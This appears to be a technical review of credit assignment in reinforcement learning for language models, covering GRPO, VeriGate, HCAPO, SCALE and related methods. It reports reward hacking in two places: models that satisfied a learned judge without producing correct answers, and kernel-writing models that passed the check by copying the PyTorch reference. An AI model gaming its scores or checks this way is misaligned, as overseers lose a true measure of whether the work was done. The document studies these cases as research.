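The formula still favors early steps when all the scores are positive, because their totals include more later scores. If every attempt has three steps that each score 0.8, the totals are 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The update then reinforces the first step and discourages the last, although the judge scored them equally. But a version that gave each step only its own score did worse in tests, averaging 25.3% against VeriGate's 27.8%.

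The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems, calculated from the scores that Agrawal and colleagues report.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of the judge's scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of the judge's scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Judge's step scores, on every problem | 21.7% |
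| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using the judge only on problems where every attempt failed made the largest difference. With this change, the worst method in the table did better than rewarding final answers alone. Using the step scores separately instead of multiplying them together added only about one more point.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved on rewarding only final answers by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for one with seven billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on each test; the average gains in percentage points are 3.0 and 1.6. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test. For the larger model, one extra correct answer on a test of 30 problems accounts for about 8 of the 12%. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no judge, also reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so VeriGate's advantage over the best method without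 step scores is small.

The evidence about reward hacking is stronger. On hard problems, training on the product of the judge's scores raised those scores quickly, while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. Wrong solutions that scored well tended to be longer and have more steps. Agrawal and colleagues then scored the solutions with a second judge that was not used in this training.

| Training method | Score from the training judge | Score from the second judge | Correct answers |
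|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the judge's scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first method had clearly trained the model to satisfy one judge. Agrawal and colleagues also take the second judge's scores as a sign that VeriGate improved the model's reasoning. That conclusion is less certain because it relies on another learned judge and because VeriGate's solutions were correct no more often.

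Step scores helped most when Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model only on the 2,969 problems where every attempt still failed after one pass. Average accuracy was 14.9% when training used final answers alone, 23.4% with the product of the judge's scores, and 24.7% with VeriGate. A flawed judge can therefore be much better than a final check that almost always returns zero. The experiment did not include easier practice problems, which might also have helped.

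The judge is also less accurate on harder problems. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard test, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on a more difficult set. VeriGate therefore depends on the judge for the problems where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

### When the final check has a hole

Final checks can be exploited too. *Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and rewarded them for correct, fast code. The models had a working reference version in PyTorch, a standard software library. A smaller model often passed the check without writing a kernel, by copying the reference or writing code that fell back on it.

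Rare successes make this worse because GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets 3.9. So when all the honest attempts fail, GRPO very strongly reinforces a single cheat that succeeds.

The researchers switched to a more capable model, which could more often succeed without cheating. On tasks that called for combining several operations into one kernel, it still took a shortcut by combining the simple operations and leaving the computationally intensive ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. They could fix this flaw by adding a rule, whereas fixing one in a learned judge usually means collecting new labels and retraining the judge.

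## Training language models on one score per attempt

DeepSeek-R1, VeriGate and the kernel-writing models in the previous section all learned through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method needs only one score per attempt and gives every token in the attempt the same credit.

### How GRPO works

For each problem in the training set, GRPO goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
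2. A program scores each answer, for example with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. It uses that number as the advantage of every token in the answer, making them all more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

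Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the advantage as

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the score of answer i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Some versions leave out the division, including the one in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

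| Answers | Score | Score minus average | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Six wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

GRPO uses the group's average score in place of a value function, so it doesn't need a critic, which for a language model may be a second network as large as the policy.

GRPO also limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 10% gets no further upward push once it reaches 12%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference version.

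A wrong answer may contain forty correct lines and one error, yet every line gets −0.58. Comparing answers partly corrects this. If all eight answers begin with the same line, its scores cancel, because two scores of +1.73 balance six of −0.58. A substitution that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer gets a total of +2.89, while a sign error in three wrong answers gets −1.73. But answers rarely share exact wording, so this works only to the extent that training on one line has the same effect on similar lines.

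The pushes cancel less exactly if the method also averages over the steps in each attempt, as Tan and colleagues do. Each step of a 50-step failure then gets a tenth of the penalty for each step of a 5-step failure.

### Groups with nothing to compare

If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a pass rate of p, all G answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At a pass rate of 1%, every answer fails in 85% of groups of 16.

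| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with identical scores | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost none |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

A training set's average pass rate can be 50% even when no group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. This happens if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half.

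A common remedy is to discard these groups and sample more problems until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups in each update steady, but it recovers no information from the failures. At a pass rate of 1%, the model has to write about 108 answers for each useful group of 16, or about 2.5 million tokens at 23,000 tokens per answer.

Discarding groups also changes how often the model learns from each problem. A problem with a 10% pass rate is kept 81% of the time, compared with 15% for a problem with a 1% pass rate, so the model learns from the easier problem more than five times as often.

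Trainers can also record each problem's pass rate and replace the problems the model never solves, rather than wait for a lucky success, then bring them back once the model has improved. Alternatively, they can start the model partway through a known solution or, as VeriGate does, use a judge's scores for individual steps when every answer fails.

### Longer attempts

*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical lengths for several kinds of task. A turn is one response from the model followed by a reply from its environment, such as the output of a program the model ran.

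| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) or online shopping (WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

A later version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens per competition problem. Agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, so a group of 16 attempts would contain about 2.1 million tokens but only 16 scores.

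The effect of this length alone is hard to judge. *From Reasoning to Agentic* estimates in one passage that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one, but this conflicts with the survey's statement that no universal multiplier exists.

### Tools and hidden state

Training agents that use tools involves difficulties that don't arise with longer mathematics solutions. In a mathematics problem, the text so far is close to the complete state, so a trainer can cut a solution after any line and sample new endings. A software agent also changes files, runs programs and contacts servers, and its text shows only part of the result. To test a different command at turn 30, the trainer has to restore everything to its state just before that turn. This can take seconds or minutes, and some things, such as a public website that has since changed, may be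 impossible to restore.

Hidden state also makes it harder to recognize a mistake. Suppose the only documentation an agent can find is out of date, so it calls a function that no longer exists. The call fails, but it may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Opening a file to look for a bug may also be a sensible check, even if the agent finds nothing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* points out that most methods don't distinguish poor decisions from missing information or useful exploration.

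Actions in these tasks also vary more in importance and are harder to check. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while a badly formatted message may do no harm. A note saved at turn 5 may become useful only at turn 25. A person can often check a line of algebra in isolation, but the value of a search depends on what it finds.

The survey describes two experiments that illustrate the difficulty of assigning credit. In RAGEN, a project on training agents, uniform credit led some agents to repeat the same action, such as calling a tool again with the same inputs. In the other, a method called CARL trained the agent only on the steps where it was least certain. CARL matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, so many of the updates in full training may have been unnecessary. But the steps where an agent is uncertain aren't always important, because it can be unsure which of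 two equally good searches to make.

### Restarting from intermediate points

VinePPO, presented in 2025, was an early attempt to give different parts of an answer different credit. It estimates the value of a point partway through a solution by having the model finish the solution from there several times. Automatic labelling of steps for process reward models uses the same method, but VinePPO uses the estimates directly to train the policy, so it doesn't need a learned critic.

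*From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that VinePPO improved on PPO with a learned critic on two sets of mathematics problems. The drawback is that VinePPO has to generate many extra endings. If a 23,000-token solution has 20 equal steps and the trainer samples eight endings from each of the 19 points between them, it generates 152 endings of about 11,500 tokens on average, or 1.75 million tokens in total. The same computation could produce 76 new attempts.

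In agent tasks, each restart also requires restoring the environment. AgentPRM, a later method, avoids restarts by training a critic with temporal-difference learning. According to the survey, its reported sample efficiency was eight times that of a process reward model trained on labels from restarts.

### Hindsight credit for agents

Hindsight methods use the outcome to reassess actions the agent has already taken, so they don't need restarts. Tan and colleagues adapted them to language-model agents in March 2026 with HCAPO. After an attempt, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. The model only scores existing text, which is much faster than writing new text.

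HCAPO divides each action's probability by the average for all actions in the attempt. This ratio, ρ, is above 1 for actions that look more likely than average in hindsight. The method then adds a hindsight term to the GRPO advantage:

A = A_GRPO + ω · (ρG − μ_H) / σ_H

Here G is the discounted final score, ω is the weight of the hindsight term, and μ_H and σ_H are the average and standard deviation of ρG in the group. In successful attempts, HCAPO replaces negative hindsight terms with zero, so it never gives an action less credit than GRPO would.

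The original theory compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead compares it with the other actions in the attempt, which can give a different answer. Suppose an attempt has two actions with these probabilities:

| Action | Before the outcome | In hindsight | Ratio in the original theory | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the only door | 99% | 99% | 1.0 | 1.25 |
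| Search an unlikely cupboard | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.75 |

In this invented example, the original theory gives the unusual search extra credit, while HCAPO favours the obvious action. A high hindsight score can therefore reflect how obvious an action was. Tan and colleagues use the average because they consider an action's probability without knowledge of the outcome too hard to calculate for free-form text.

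HCAPO also does little to assign credit within failed attempts. If a failed attempt scores 0, then ρG is 0 for every action in it, so the method can't pick out the good steps. If every attempt in the group fails, there is no successful one to compare them with.

HCAPO still outperformed GRPO in experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, succeeding in 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks compared with 77.6%, and in 73.8% of WebShop tasks compared with 66.1%. An optional step that spreads credit across neighbouring actions raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. HCAPO's WebShop attempts also became shorter, at about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8.

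GiGPO, an earlier method, compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. It reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. These results are within about a point of HCAPO's, and both methods varied by one to three points between training runs, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

### Using advice to estimate credit

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses written advice to assign credit. For each state in an episode, a second language model reads what happened afterwards and writes advice for that state. The training procedure adds the advice to the policy's prompt and measures how the probability of each action changes:

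Â(s,a) = β · log[ π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ] + c(s)

Here π is the policy without the advice, π′ is the policy with it, β sets the scale, and c(s) is the same for every action in a state. If the advice raises the probability of turning left from 50% to 80%, the logarithm is +0.47 for turning left and −0.92 for turning right. The next update trains the policy to make similar choices without the advice.

The paper proves that, for any two policies, this ratio matches the advantage under some reward function, but that function may not be the task's real reward. If the advice is wrong, the method can calculate accurate advantages for a goal other than the task's.

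The first experiment used a row of squares with a key at one end and a door at the other, which is simple enough that the true advantages can be calculated. The method needed about 10 episodes to estimate them as accurately as Monte Carlo did with about 1,000. However, a pre-trained model may already encode the fact that keys open doors, while Monte Carlo uses no such prior information.

The second experiment used four tasks from BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. A three-billion-parameter model learned with advice from the larger GPT-4o mini, which succeeded at most 40% of the time when playing alone. Training with advice took about a tenth as many steps in the environment as PPO with another three-billion-parameter model, and about a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network that had no pre-training.

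These comparisons favour the new method because the PPO agents had no adviser and the larger one started from a different base model. Counting steps in the environment also leaves out the work of writing advice for every state. A closer comparison was with a method that used whole-episode rewards without credit for individual steps. It was competitive only on the task where the untrained model already succeeded 25% of the time.

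The researchers also replaced the advice with simple messages about whether to keep or change an action, and the agent still learned well with only 70% of the messages correct. Random messages would be correct about half the time. The current version of the method works only when the program can list every possible action, so it would need changes for agents that write long text or code.

### A critic that predicts success

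Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, first tested how well an ordinary PPO critic ranks actions. They took agents partway through ALFWorld and WebShop tasks, tried several actions from the same point, and ran the task to completion several times after each. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the average results of those runs. The critic's rankings became less accurate as the distance from the end of the task grew, falling close to chance.

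Part of this decline could come from the test itself. Averages over a limited number of attempts are noisy, and early actions may make only a small difference. Even a perfect critic would then disagree with the measured order fairly often.

The SCALE method adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed. An action's credit depends on how this prediction changes, much as RUDDER uses changes in the predicted return. Suppose the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.6, then to 0.3, and the attempt succeeds, which counts as 1. The three changes are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.7.

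SCALE also gives each action a share of later changes, with less weight on more distant ones. If the weight halves with each further step, the three actions get credits of 0.225, 0.05 and 0.7. The second action made success less likely, but its credit is still slightly positive because the agent recovered afterwards.

The critic may be wrong, so SCALE gives this credit a weight that depends on how accurate the critic is. The weight is the product of two measures of how much better the critic's predictions are than always guessing the average success rate. If half of all attempts succeed, always guessing 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the critic's mean squared error is 0.15 and its predictions are right on average, both measures are 0.4 and the weight is 0.16.

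It isn't obvious why a second output should help, because when the only reward is 1 for success, the undiscounted expected return equals the probability of success. The two outputs then differ mainly in discounting and in how training penalizes their errors.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of SCALE separately with an eight-billion-parameter model on two tool-use benchmarks. The table shows average success over four attempts per task.

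| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.3% | 39.9% |
| SCALE with the success output but no credit from it | 46.3% | 44.0% |
| Full SCALE | 51.8% | 49.1% |

Using the success prediction for credit added about five points on each benchmark. But without the success output, SCALE still scored 7 points higher than PPO on BFCL-v4 and 13 points higher on AppWorld, so about half of the total improvement came from other differences between the two set-ups.

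SCALE also did better than most other recent methods. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on ALFWorld and 4.1 on WebShop. On AppWorld with the eight-billion-parameter model, it had a slightly lower average success rate than SeeUPO.

### When an action's effect can be known

HCAPO, the advice method and SCALE all estimate credit from records of what the agent did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives two results on when such estimates can show an action's real effect.

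If a trainer can copy the exact situation before an action, it can estimate the action's effect by comparing pairs of attempts. The agent takes the action in one copy and an alternative in the other, then the same policy finishes both attempts under the same scoring rule. The average difference in score over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to the alternative.

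The credit an action gets depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the policy that finishes the task. Running a test may be better than doing nothing but worse than fixing an obvious error, and it may help only an agent that can understand the test's output. The copied starting points must match in more than their text. Even in mathematics, rerunning a model on the same text can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation, so the survey recommends repeating identical branches to measure this noise.

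The second result is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a server has two modes that are equally common but do not appear in the log. The recorded agent always used tool A in mode 1 and tool B in mode 2, and it always succeeded. Both of these worlds fit the log:

| | A in mode 1 | A in mode 2 | B in mode 1 | B in mode 2 | Effect of choosing A over B |
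|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Works | Works | Fails | Works | +50 points |
| Second world | Works | Fails | Works | Works | −50 points |

The log contains only tool A in mode 1 and tool B in mode 2. Both combinations work in both worlds, so more records of the same kind would not show which tool is better.

An agent that learns from its own attempts has some protection. If the log contains everything the agent saw, its choice can depend on the hidden mode only through that text. If it chooses between the tools at random, it will eventually try each one in both modes. This is why the basic policy gradient remains correct on average in tasks with hidden state. The danger is greater when the records come from another agent or a person, or omit something that influenced the choice.

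Credit predicted by a model can still speed up training, even if it doesn't measure an action's true effect. But higher success rates alone don't show that a method found the actions that mattered, so the survey recommends checking the predictions against restored attempts.

### Whether finer credit pays

The strongest evidence for finer credit comes from large improvements over GRPO. These results are for seven-billion-parameter models:

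| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 83.8% |

Tan and colleagues took the results for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO from earlier papers instead of retraining those agents. Liu and colleagues report identical figures for all three, so both papers probably rely on the same earlier runs. If those runs used poor settings for GRPO, both papers overstate the benefit of finer credit assignment.

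Unequal comparisons are common in this field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* audited 42 papers and found that 40 compared their method with one that scores whole attempts. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Ten repeated the training to measure how much results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The audit covers only papers that propose new methods, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that didn't work.

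Uniform credit also has a strong record, including DeepSeek-R1's large gains in mathematics. It is noisy, but a trainer can reduce the noise by sampling more answers, which in mathematics can be done without resetting an environment. Finer credit is therefore worthwhile only if it improves training more than using the same computation to sample extra answers would.

Methods that add little computation are easier to justify over sampling more attempts. HCAPO's hindsight scoring takes about 8.3% of training time, enough for only one or two more attempts per group of 16. So few extra attempts would be unlikely to raise ALFWorld success by 14 points. SCALE's training time per iteration is also close to GRPO's. Restarting from many points takes far more computation, and its advantage over sampling more answers is less clear.

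According to the survey, no paper has systematically compared many attempts with uniform credit against fewer attempts with finer credit on a fixed budget. The survey's author expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as attempts get longer. This is plausible because a longer attempt uses more of the budget, and uniform credit gives the same score to more unrelated actions. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, well short of the 64 turns in the software-engineering example. The experiments with HCAPO, written advice and SCALE also used models with at most eight billion parameters.
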